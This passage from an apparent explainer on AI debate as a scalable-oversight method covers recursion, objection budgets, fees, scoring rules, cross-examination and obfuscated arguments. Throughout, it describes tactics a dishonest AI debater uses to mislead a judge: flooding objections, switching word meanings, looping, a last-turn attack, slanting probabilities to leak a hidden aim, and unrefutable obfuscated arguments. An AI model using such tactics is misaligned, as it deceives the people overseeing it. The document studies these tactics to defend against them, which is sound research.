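If the proponent relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick has only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The odds also multiply across rounds. If each of five rounds has a one in four chance of picking the claim that contains the error, the chance of following the error all the way down is about one in a thousand, so a developer would have to repeat the debate many times. A critic who can locate the error should be free to go there directly, with random choice as a fallback for when the critic can't.

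### True claims that add up to a false answer

Recursion assumes that a false answer rests on at least one false subclaim. The prime-counting example shows how a dishonest debater can get around this. Suppose that "between 5 and 10" includes both 5 and 10. There are then two primes in that range, 5 and 7, just as the dishonest side says. There are also three primes up to 5, namely 2, 3 and 5. Both counts are correct, but they add up to five primes up to 10, one too many, because 5 appears in both. An honest side that has to attack one of the two counts will lose. (A debater who switches between the two meanings during the debate poses a different problem, which cross-examination addresses.)

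The same trick works in ordinary language. A debater who wants to show that the water level falls when the ice cube melts could make three true points: ice takes up more room than the water it turns into, the air in the bubble escapes, and the cube and its air therefore become a smaller volume of water. These points don't show that the level falls, because part of the cube was already above the surface. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space that the ice took up below the surface.

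The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano made this option a fixed part of every round and called it the meta-debate. Each argument comes with an additional question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The debaters can contest it and take it into the next round like any subclaim. In the ice debate, the honest side would accept all three points, dispute the additional question, and use the next round to explain that only the volume below the surface matters. The meta-debate does not help an honest critic who suspects that one of the subclaims is false but cannot tell which, because the fault then lies in a claim rather than in how the claims fit together.

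An experiment by the research organization Ought (2020) suggests that judges find such questions hard. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. This task is very close to the additional question, but the experts had no further round to argue about it.

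The judges' combined verdicts were right for 69% of the 49 arguments that had subclaims, compared with 55% when judges saw only the main claim. Ought chose the rules for combining the verdicts after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices gave results not far above chance. With the settings Ought used to study the mistakes, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims. In eight of those nine, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no passage in the review stated what was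 missing. A debater who disputes the additional question can explain the gap in its own words, so the format should do better than Ought's, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

### Whether general doubt returns

The additional question also lets dishonest critics once again object to any argument without first finding a false claim. A critic can say in every round that the argument's claims do not support its answer, which is close to unfocused doubt.

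The format does discourage this objection more than free-form debate did. A critic who sends it forward gives up all its other objections, since only one pair survives. In the next round, the critic must also support the objection with subclaims, which the proponent can contest in turn. "The total counts 5 twice" is a subclaim that a judge can check. A critic with no such reason has to invent one, and recursion handles specific falsehoods of that kind well.

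But the critic can avoid giving a checkable reason by making the same move again. The next round has its own additional question, and the critic can reply there that the proponent's new claims don't add up either. After a few rounds, the debate is about whether some claims show that other claims support a third set. At the maximum depth, the judge has to rule on how a group of claims fits together rather than on a plain fact such as a version number. The critic can therefore still raise some general doubt, and whether it wins depends on the judge. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, and gave even most of the false claims an average probability above 50%. Such judges would probably dismiss a baseless doubt, but they would also let misleading arguments through. The Llama judge in the Qwen experiment, by contrast, came to reject correct solutions because the critic condemned them,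 so it would be a poor choice to rule on this question.

Designers can limit the damage by requiring that the subclaims support the answer in a simple way. When an argument only adds two counts, a judge can see whether the two ranges overlap, and a critic has little room for vague complaints. In Li and colleagues' proofs, the debaters and the judge agree beforehand on a simple rule for getting from the subclaims to the answer, such as requiring that all or most of them be true. The rule may exclude a correct argument if its structure is too hard to verify.

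That requirement will exclude some honest arguments. Ought's method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims, and in six of those cases the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small set of subclaims and quotations. A review can spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film innovative without calling it innovative. Someone who read the whole review would understand that the film is innovative, but no single sentence would convince a judge who saw only that sentence.

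## Limits and charges on claims and objections

The 2019 rules narrowed the dispute and also limited the length of objections. A debater could raise any number of objections in a round, but together they had to fit into 250 characters. To save space, Barnes and colleagues let debaters number a passage and refer back to it as "(3)", for example. The limit still made even honest debaters ambiguous, so judges could not simply rule against whoever was unclear.

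### Equal and unequal budgets

Giving both sides the same limit doesn't help when objections are shorter than answers, even though it looks fair. In the invented example from the opening section, an answer takes three times as many statements as an objection, so the proponent can answer at most a third of the objections, whatever the shared limit. With five statements each, a true claim looks 34% likely to fail. With thirty each, twenty objections go unanswered and the figure is 88%. A limit of three lowers it to 19% and a limit of one lowers it to 10%, but with only one statement the proponent cannot answer anything.

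American policy debate has the same problem. In the high school version, each team speaks for 26 minutes in total. But the team opposing the proposition gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute speech separated only by a cross-examination, and the other team then has five minutes to answer both. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes token limits for AI debaters and raises the possibility that they would respond by inventing a compressed language, much as human debaters learned to talk fast.

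Equal limits do less harm when each side has its own case to make. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each debater defended one of two rival statements in three turns of up to 100 words, a limit meant to hold the judges' attention. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The experiment did not compare different limits, so the limit may have helped or hurt accuracy.

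Giving the proponent fifteen statements and the critic five lets the proponent answer every objection. But a dishonest proponent can fill its fifteen statements with new false claims, and an honest critic that has used up its five can't challenge them. David Africa, a former debating champion who commented on the policy-debate post, adds that asymmetric rules are harder to analyze and may weaken the benefit of training a model against itself.

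The Google DeepMind experiments set word limits for critiques and rebuttals but not for the original solution. The prompt also warned the proponent to expect an attack, so it could answer likely objections in advance. Kenton and colleagues report similar accuracy at 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. They acknowledge that the limits deprive an honest critic of room to explain a subtle error. They still think some such restriction is necessary for now, given the results of their runs without one.

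Limiting the proponent's claims worked badly. In a run without a critic, the same team made the proponent write its solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum length. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and later fell faster. The team suspects that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

### Why no fixed ratio is safe

The three-to-one budget also assumes that an answer is never more than three times as long as the objection. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyze a simple model in which no such ratio exists. The world is a long list of facts, and each debater reveals one fact per turn. The debaters never lie, since the judge could check and punish a lie. The judge updates correctly on each fact but will hear only *N* facts from each side.

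If each debater can reveal *N* facts and the answer depends on no more than *N*, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the truth wins. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 facts, the verdict can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if ten facts hold, and each is 50% likely beforehand. An honest proponent with five turns can establish five of them. If the critic doesn't mention the other five, the judge gives the claim a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, even though it is true.

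Kovařík and Carey also construct a distraction in which the answer depends on a rare problem and an equally rare fix. When the critic reveals that the problem is present, the judge's estimate drops to zero until the proponent uses a turn to show that the fix is present too. In a harsher version, the fix has *k* parts, so the proponent needs *k* turns to answer one statement by the critic. Since *k* can be any number, no budget ratio is always enough. A fine for false statements wouldn't help either, because the critic's statement is true.

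Reversing the speaking order is an easy way to check a debate for problems. If the debaters' scores change much, the debate is probably tracking the truth poorly.

### One objection at a time

Limiting the number of *live* objections works better against flooding. The critic may raise a second objection only after the proponent has had the chance to answer the first. With five statements each, the proponent has room to answer the first objection but not the second, so the apparent chance of failure is 10% instead of 34%. With ten each, the proponent answers three objections, and the apparent chance of failure is still 10%, instead of 52%. Ending the debate once the proponent has too few statements left for a full answer would remove even this 10%.

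DeepMind came close to this rule by prompting the critic to find the "single, outcome-changing error" and ignore minor issues. The trained critic still raised trivial objections, so the rule limits the number of bad objections but does little to improve their quality.

A limit on the number of objections can stop an honest critic from building a case out of many weak points. Suppose that a claim is false and starts at even odds. The critic has ten independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds against the claim. The dishonest proponent has two, each of which multiplies the odds in its favor by eight. A judge who hears everything arrives at odds of 2¹⁰ to 8², or 16 to 1, against the claim. If each side may present only two pieces, the odds are 8² to 2², or 16 to 1, in favor. Letting the critic present all ten doesn't help if the judge asks only whether each objection is fatal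 by itself, because none of them is.

For evidence of this kind, Kovařík and Carey suggest a more flexible limit. If both sides present their strongest points first, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side can't catch up. For example, if a debater's last point doubled the odds and they have three turns left, they can shift the odds by a factor of eight at most.

### Limits on depth, and how much the judge must read

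A limit on the number of rounds does little harm to an honest critic that knows where the error is. If the debate about the 1,024-step argument has to stop after seven rounds of halving rather than ten, the judge must rule on a block of eight steps instead of one. Debaters can also divide each claim into four parts, the most that the 2019 rules allowed, and reach a single step in five rounds.

Arguments in ordinary language can branch into many claims. Barnes and Christiano mapped an honest argument about icebergs that already had more than twenty claims when only one of its branches had reached a point the judge could settle.

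It may make more sense to limit what the judge reads than what the debaters write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a question correctly. The debate itself may be of any length. Take a computation built from *s* simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The first debater writes down the value of every gate. The second either accepts this or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate it is, then the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes

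log₂ *s* + 3

bits. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. A dishonest critic cannot flood this debate or stay vague, because it has to name one gate, and if that gate is correct it loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to every question that a debate of polynomial length can settle. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. One of them then writes out, step by step, how the judge would reach a verdict, and the other points to a mistake. The number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length. This is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question. Picking bits at random and tolerating errors a third of the time saves the judge at most three bits.

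These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the faulty gate. It is an open problem whether the figures hold for limited debaters, and whether real language models come close to them. Checking 23 bits may also involve a lot of reading, because a sentence from the middle of a long argument, unlike a gate's value, often makes no sense on its own. Li and colleagues, who let the critic object that an argument is too fragile, count how often a protocol requires human judgment, which is closer to the real burden on the judge.

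### Paying to choose the next question

Barnes and Christiano call it looping when the dishonest debater returns to the same question every time it wins a random draw. To counter this, they proposed a *recursion payment*. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose what comes next. If neither would, the debate ends and the judge decides. If only one would, it gives up that part of its score and chooses. If both would, a random draw decides which of them does.

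Suppose that winning is worth 1 and that a debater loses a fee of 0.05 for each extra round it controls. The honest debater would win 40% of the time if the debate stopped now, and 90% of the time after three more rounds on the right questions. It should request those rounds, since they raise its expected score by 0.5 and the fees total only 0.15. If the dishonest debater also requests rounds and wastes every one it controls, it takes six rounds on average to get the three useful ones. The honest debater is still charged for only three, while the dishonest one loses an average of 0.15 in fees without changing the outcome.

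A depth limit makes looping worthwhile again for the dishonest debater. If this debate must stop after six rounds, the honest debater gets its three choices only 66% of the time. Assuming that having fewer than three is useless, blocking raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning by 17 percentage points. It loses about 0.13 in fees, so it still gains overall. A fee of 0.07 would deter it. Designers who want both a fee and a depth limit therefore have to set them together.

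A higher fee also discourages honest critics who do not know where the error is. If finding a single false step takes ten rounds of halving, such a critic would pay 0.5 in fees at the original rate for a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

Elasky also sees these payments as a way to address the problem of saving an attack until the final speech. The proponent can buy another round and explain what is wrong with the attack, so nobody is sure of having the last word. This seems better than banning new arguments because the judge does not have to recognize which arguments are new, but it makes the length of the debate unpredictable.

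### Why a losing debater keeps objecting

In the structured format, the last disputed point decides the whole debate, so Barnes and colleagues worried about how debaters would use objections and concessions. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better chance of success, such as one that would fool the judge 15% of the time, even though that objection is almost certainly bad.

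The honest debater's reply is also distorted, because it does better to contest an objection only if this gives it a better chance of winning than conceding. Suppose the objection is false, and the debater would win 85% of the time by contesting it but 88% of the time by conceding and letting it become part of its argument. The debater then does better to concede, even though the objection is false.

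This undermines the judge's instructions, which allow the judge to treat a claim as true if both sides accept it. Judges were also told that when a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, they should assume that they, as judges, would probably have found any of those objections valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was the wrong inference, but they had no replacement. The right inference depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on what the judge will infer.

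A fee for continuing would reduce the problem. The objection above improves the dishonest debater's chances by five percentage points, so a fee of 0.06 would outweigh the gain. The debater would still gain from objections with a 20% chance of fooling the judge.

### Scores for stated probabilities

Limits and fees treat all objections alike, however confident the debater is. Debaters could instead state probabilities and be scored for accuracy. Barnes and Christiano explain why the prize can't simply go to whoever was closer. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater would win whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

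A *proper scoring rule* gives a debater its best average score when it states the probability it actually believes. Under the logarithmic score, for example, a debater who gives a claim probability *p* scores ln *p* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. All scores are zero or below, and higher is better.

| Stated probability | Score if true (98% of cases) | Score if false (2% of cases) | Average score |
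|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater still scores slightly higher in the 98% of cases where the claim is true, but it loses so heavily in the rest that honesty scores higher on average. Training must therefore maximize the average score, not the number of wins. It also needs many debates, because in 36% of runs of fifty such debates the claim is true every time, so exaggeration looks like the better strategy.

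The same score penalizes a critic that doubts every step. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, all sound, and the critic gives each a 10% chance of error. If errors are independent, these estimates imply only a 12% chance that the whole argument holds (0.9²⁰). But the critic scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 on each step, or −2.1 over all twenty, while a proponent who gives each step a 99.9% chance of being sound scores −0.02 in total. If the judge checks only one step, the critic loses only 0.105, and it would accept that loss if it could still earn 1 by getting the argument rejected. The score should therefore replace the prize for winning.

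The score also depends on the judge's verdict on each step, which may be wrong. Suppose the judge mistakenly rejects 4% of sound steps. A critic who anticipates these mistakes and gives every sound step a 96% chance averages −0.168, beating an honest proponent who says 99.9% and averages −0.277. For the proponent to outscore the critic, the judge must accept about 99% of sound steps. Barnes and Christiano met the same threshold in their honest physics arguments, where the debaters' largest disagreement over a final claim was roughly 100% against 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable."

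Probabilities let an honest critic say precisely that an argument contains an error without knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano have debaters condition each answer on the earlier ones. A critic who knows that one of two claims is false gives the first a 50% chance, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. In a twenty-step argument with one false step, the critic gives the first step 19/20, the second 18/19 if the first is true, and so on down to zero for the last. The product is zero, which matches the critic's belief that the argument fails. Without conditioning, the critic would have to give every step 95%, which implies a 36% chance that the argument holds.

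In a long argument, though, each answer carries very little information. If one step in a thousand is false, the honest critic gives the first step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the dishonest proponent says 99.99%, the critic's average advantage on that step is 0.0014, about a sixtieth of the honest debater's advantage in the 98% example. Even occasional mistakes by the judge would cancel this advantage.

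## Cross-examination and commitment to specific answers

Limits, fees and scores all depend on the judge knowing what a claim means. When a debate narrows to a single short claim, the judge often doesn't know, because each round drops most of the text that made the claim clear. Barnes and colleagues found that ambiguity became a serious problem once they had debaters narrow the dispute, and that dishonest debaters could exploit it.

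### One word, two meanings

In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest side's count of two primes "between 5 and 10" is right if "between" includes 5, but its total then counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the count is wrong because 7 is the only prime left. The dishonest side loses if it has to pick a meaning at the start, but it may not lose if it can wait for the honest side's objection. It can then say it meant to include 5 if the honest side disputes the count, or to exclude 5 if the honest side disputes the addition. Only one of these disputes goes forward, so the judge hears only the explanation that makes the disputed step correct.

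In one of the subtler cases from the physics debates, a dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Displacement" may mean the volume of ice alone below the waterline, which does increase but gives no reason for the water to spill. It may also mean the volume that the ice and trapped air together take up below the waterline. An increase in that volume would make the water rise, but it stays the same.

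To explain the switch, an honest debater must compare what the opponent implied in one round with what it defends in another. Barnes and colleagues report that this didn't work reliably, and they expect the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than displacement. Asking the opponent to clarify uses up the judge's attention and gives the opponent time to work out which meaning will suit it. One clarification may not be enough, since "displacement" could also refer to weight rather than volume, or to air as well as water.

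### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues solve this by saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has access to what led up to the statement but not to what came after, including which claim the debate pursued next. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time. The questioner can ask roughly ten times, then choose one exchange to show the judge in place of an argument. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long.

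In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. Its next move depends on the answers.

| Answers from the copies | Honest debater's next move |
|---|---|
| Mostly "ice alone" | Accept that the displacement increases, but dispute that the water therefore spills over |
| Mostly "ice and air" | Dispute that the displacement increases |
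| Some of each | Show the judge that the answers contradict each other |
| No clear answer | Rephrase the question, then quote the refusal |

The copies can't all choose the convenient meaning because they don't know which meaning will turn out to be convenient. Suppose at least half of them would say "ice alone" and the debater later insists on "ice and air". Ten tries would then produce at least one contradicting answer 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). The judge has instructions to rule against any debater who is proven to have lied, so one such answer can decide the debate.

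Refusing to answer can also hurt a debater. If a debater calls a question badly framed and won't say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote that refusal when the debater later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues call their general argument for the method "hand-wavy" and think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

Questioning an earlier copy of a language model only requires deleting the later messages and asking again. Some versions of cross-examination delete more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. This tests what the model believes, but a copy that has never seen the argument can't explain what "displacement" meant in it. Keeping the earlier context also protects an honest debater who uses a symbol in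 two senses, such as *x* for 2 in one step and for its square in another, because the copy saved at each step has the context that shows which sense applies.

No debater wrote the question under debate, so no saved copy of a debater can explain it. Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", a person with about as much knowledge of physics as the judge, who answers questions about the wording without seeing the debate or the correct answer.

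### Making a critic say what it rejects

The same method can commit a critic to a specific answer. Suppose the critic objects that step four of an argument ignores the effect of temperature. The proponent asks a saved copy of the critic what would settle the matter, and the copy answers that measurements at 5°C and 35°C would. If the proponent supplies them, the critic can't easily claim that it wanted measurements at 50°C.

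The proponent can respond to unfocused doubt by asking separate copies of the critic which step they reject. If they all name step four, the debate can narrow to that specific objection. If they name different steps, the judge learns that the critic had no particular error in mind. The proponent can respond to a flood of twenty objections by asking which one the critic would let decide the debate.

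Cross-examination might also help against the back-stab strategy from the Qwen experiment, in which the critic first called a proposal apparently correct and then condemned it in the final turn. In its rebuttal, the proponent could ask a copy of the critic, saved after the first critique, whether it sees any error. If the copy answers no, the judge can weigh that answer against the closing attack. If it names an error, the proponent can respond while it still has a turn. The experiment had no such rule, and a critic trained under it might learn to condemn every proposal from the start, as the critic in the two-turn version could.

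A dishonest critic can also claim that a sound step is flawed and stick to that claim through every question. Cross-examination does not refute the objection, but it stops the critic from changing it while the proponent is answering.

### Why cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, even with perfect debaters. A computer can work out the best play by trying every possible debate in turn, storing only one transcript at a time. The judge can read only a transcript of polynomial length, so this takes only polynomial memory.

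Barnes and colleagues connect this limit to ambiguity. Repeated halving finds the error in a long computation only if the debaters can write down the computer's full state at each midpoint. If the state is longer than the whole debate, they can only describe it. After a few rounds, they have only descriptions of the start, the midpoint and the end. Many exact midpoint states may match the description and be consistent with the first half, and many others with the second half, even if no state is consistent with both. As with "between", the honest debater can't tell which half to dispute.

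Cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is thought to be much larger. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, so even checking one can take exponential time. For example, a short program might define a network of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points by computing whether any two of them are linked. Alice claims that the points can be colored with three colors so that no linked pair matches. Nobody could write out such a coloring. If Bob asks her for the colors of two linked points, she can make up two different colors whether or not a full coloring exists.

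With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about the first point and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows about the other's question, so each answer can depend only on the point it was asked about. The colors that the copies would give most often for each point make up a complete coloring. If no valid coloring exists, this one must give some linked pair the same color. With three colors, the most common answer comes up at least a third of the time, so asking about each point in that pair ten times gives Bob the matching colors at least 96% of the time. The judge only has to run the program once to confirm that the points are linked. If a valid coloring exists, an honest Alice has all her copies answer from the same one, and Bob never finds a linked pair with the same color.

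In this example, Alice must know an entire coloring, and Bob must find one bad pair among an astronomical number, so both need unlimited computing power. Bob must also be able to predict how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows whatever the other knows. If Alice and her copies could secretly agree on a coloring, Bob wouldn't know which pair to ask about. Real debaters may fail to predict each other even if they are copies, because each has reason to spend its effort on its own side.

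*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which compares alignment methods by the problems they can solve in theory, notes that debate can solve a smaller class of problems if perfect play is not assumed. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check.

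Cross-examination can still save the judge time in such cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that an honest debater needs only slightly more time than it would take to solve the problem alone. In their protocol without cross-examination, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. With it, the work depends mainly on the length of a single question to a human. For a model drafting a contract, this is roughly the difference between reading the whole draft and reading one clause. (In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" more narrowly, for a debate in which one side carries out a computation and the other checks a single step.)

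### Consistent answers that lean to one side

Cross-examination catches a debater that changes its answers, but it may miss one that slants every answer slightly in the same direction. This weakness matters in a second protocol from 2023, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for steps that depend on uncertain human judgment.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At each step, the proponent states the probability that a human would answer yes to a question, such as a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The debaters then draw a random number to decide whether the review treats the study as flawed. Each debater gets a number from a copy of the other, and they combine the two so that neither side can rig the result. The critic may stop the debate at any step, but it must dispute the probability stated there rather than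 complain about the review as a whole. The judge then checks that probability against fresh human answers.

This check requires great precision. Suppose that a small change in the human answers can change the final result by at most the same amount. Under the paper's formulas, the judge then needs about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute, and rejects any stated probability off by more than about a sixth of a percentage point. These constants were chosen for a proof, so a practical version could probably work with far fewer answers.

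In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a proponent that uses this remaining tolerance to pursue a second aim. For example, it may correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the same case, it can shift every probability by up to 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on its chance of winning. The information leaked this way grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. With a shift this small, the proponent would need millions of steps to convey most of the answer to a yes-or-no question, so this strategy is a danger only in very long debates.

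Holland and colleagues counter this by letting the critic object that the stated probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last *W* steps. The smallest shift that this check is guaranteed to catch shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*. A window of 256 steps catches the largest shift that could pass the original check under their proof. A proponent that shifts its answers this much then wins less than 1% of debates, while an honest one wins at least 60%. However, the new check requires the judge to examine more steps.

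This kind of objection might also be useful in cases that don't involve hidden aims. The critic doesn't have to name a faulty step, but its complaint is still specific enough for the judge to check by averaging.

### Versions for human debaters

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an opponent's earlier statement can return the debate to the round where the opponent made that statement. The opponent confirms what it meant, and the debate restarts from there. If a debate ends without either side going back, each could predict the other's answers, as in the theory. However, a losing debater could keep going back, so this version depends on good faith. Barnes and Christiano later asked debaters to explain in advance how they would answer, to make surprises rarer.

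In the second version, Alice and Bob each have a teammate who leaves the room. During the debate, Alice and Bob write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a meaning to suit the later debate, she can challenge his answer. Bob's teammate reads the debate and the notes up to the original statement, then answers the same question. Alice's teammate reads everything, sees both answers without being told who wrote which, and guesses which came from Bob's teammate. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

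The team had not tested this version when it published the rules, and readers pointed out loopholes in the comments. A blind guess is right half the time, so a side with less than a 50% chance of winning gains from a baseless challenge. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success. The challenge also lets Alice's teammate see what has happened since leaving the room, which could help their team coordinate. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to deny the honest team a challenge.

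The same commenter suggested asking yes-or-no questions and letting Alice win whenever Bob and his teammate give different answers. Another reader replied that Bob's team could then always say yes. One remedy is to reverse the question at random, so that one of them is asked whether Bob is thinking of a dog and the other is asked whether he is not thinking of a dog. This works only if they can't tell which version is reversed. Alice could also phrase her questions so that "yes" helps her case.

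Yes-or-no questions also expose fewer tricks than questions that require a specific answer. Suppose Bob is meant to be thinking of one word, but secretly changes it whenever Alice gets close. He can still keep his yes-or-no answers consistent. If his teammate has to name the word, the trick fails unless Bob committed to a word in his notes.

In Barnes and Christiano's later, simpler version of the team rule, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the cross-examination questions. Debaters can't gamble on a guess, and they have a reason to write clear notes.

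### How debaters could abuse the rule

Letting the questioner choose which answer to show can hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater's copies misread a question 5% of the time, ten tries produce at least one misleading answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would mostly solve this but would take more of the judge's time.

The questioner can also make mistakes more likely by asking obscure questions. One commenter worried about questions like whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, which two honest people might well answer differently. Demanding a yes or no makes this problem worse. "Is the King of France bald?" has no good yes-or-no answer, because France has no king. Barnes and Christiano avoid some of these problems by having the judge decide which of two answers is better rather than whether a claim is true.

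Cross-examination could bring back objection flooding, because a dishonest debater can collect trivial contradictions on side issues, and each one takes longer to explain than to quote. But if the judge ignores contradictions on minor points, a debater caught in a lie will argue that the point was minor. Limiting the number of quoted exchanges would help, just as limiting the number of ordinary objections does.

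A dishonest debater who can't win may try to force a draw by causing delay and confusion. Barnes and colleagues think cross-examination could create new ways to do this. For example, a debater could ask for every question to be rephrased. The judge could treat repeated refusals as a loss, but an honest debater who faces confused questions would then lose too.

Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies where neither side would gain by switching. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give the same answer without its opponent predicting it, but the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If one team settles on rock, the other knows this and plays paper. If the teammates choose at random,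 they match only a third of the time.

Training changes all copies of a model together, so a dishonest debater might keep switching stories. An honest debater has less reason to switch, because it loses nothing if its opponent can predict its answers. This switching may therefore do little harm if honest answers beat every dishonest story, but Barnes and colleagues warn that it could make training behave strangely.

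### Evidence that it works

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in their human debates, but they give no win rates. A brief search for trials of the saved-copy rule with language models in 2025 and 2026 found none, although the rule is much easier to apply to models than to people.

The closest experiment found was in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where two GPT-4o debaters argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true. In their own turns, human judges could question either debater. But the debaters could see the whole debate so far when they answered, so they could adapt their answers to what had happened since their earlier statements.

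According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, early debate experiments focused on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test in which the judge sees only short, verified quotes from a text. Both sides argue from the same fixed text, which probably leaves less room for shifting definitions than there was in the physics debates. These experiments may therefore have had little need for cross-examination.

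### When an honest critic does not know the answer

An honest critic may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is faulty. If the proponent insists that it name the step, copies of the critic may guess differently, and the proponent can quote their conflicting answers to make the critic look dishonest. The rules therefore have to accept "one of the steps is wrong, but I can't tell which" as a full answer, since all copies of an honest critic can give it.

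A dishonest critic attacking a sound argument can give the same answer just as consistently, since it has no details to remember. Questions about the steps won't help the judge tell the two critics apart.

Asking why the critic thinks the conclusion is false may be more useful. An honest critic may have a separate calculation that gives a different result, which the debaters can then examine. A dishonest critic has to invent a case against a true conclusion, and all its copies have to tell the same story. If the invented case is short, the proponent can probably find the error. If it is long and complicated enough, the proponent may be no more able to find the error than the honest critic was.

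## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

By 2020, the OpenAI team had a rule against each trick it had seen dishonest debaters use: recursion against evasion, the additional question against misleading arguments, cross-examination against shifting meanings, and payments against looping. Barnes and Christiano found that even with these rules, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters may know that the conclusion is false but neither can say which step is wrong.

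Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play in a debate might take more computing power than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing about physics in ordinary language can often create such situations, and that the resulting arguments look much like honest ones.

### The factoring example

The simplest example concerns a large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest side claims that the number is prime.

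A quick calculation can show that 221 isn't prime, without finding a factor. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 221, the remainder is 16, so 221 can't be prime. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is far harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no known algorithm can factor in polynomial time, and that the RSA cryptosystem is secure only because factoring is so hard.

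To defend the claim that 221 is prime, the dishonest side divides the possible factors into ranges. If 221 had any factors, at least one would be 14 or less, because 15 × 15 is already 225. It therefore claims that 221 has

- no factor from 2 to 5,
- no factor from 6 to 10, and
- no factor from 11 to 14.

Together, these claims would prove that 221 is prime. The third is false, because 13 × 17 = 221, and an honest critic can find this out by trying each number in turn.

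Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, for which this is hopeless. The critic can use the quick test to confirm that one of the ranges contains a factor, but it can't tell which. If it could always pick the right range, it could find the factor in about a thousand rounds of halving, which would give it a fast way to factor huge numbers. The dishonest side doesn't know where the factor is either, but it only has to divide up the range and say "no factor here" each time.

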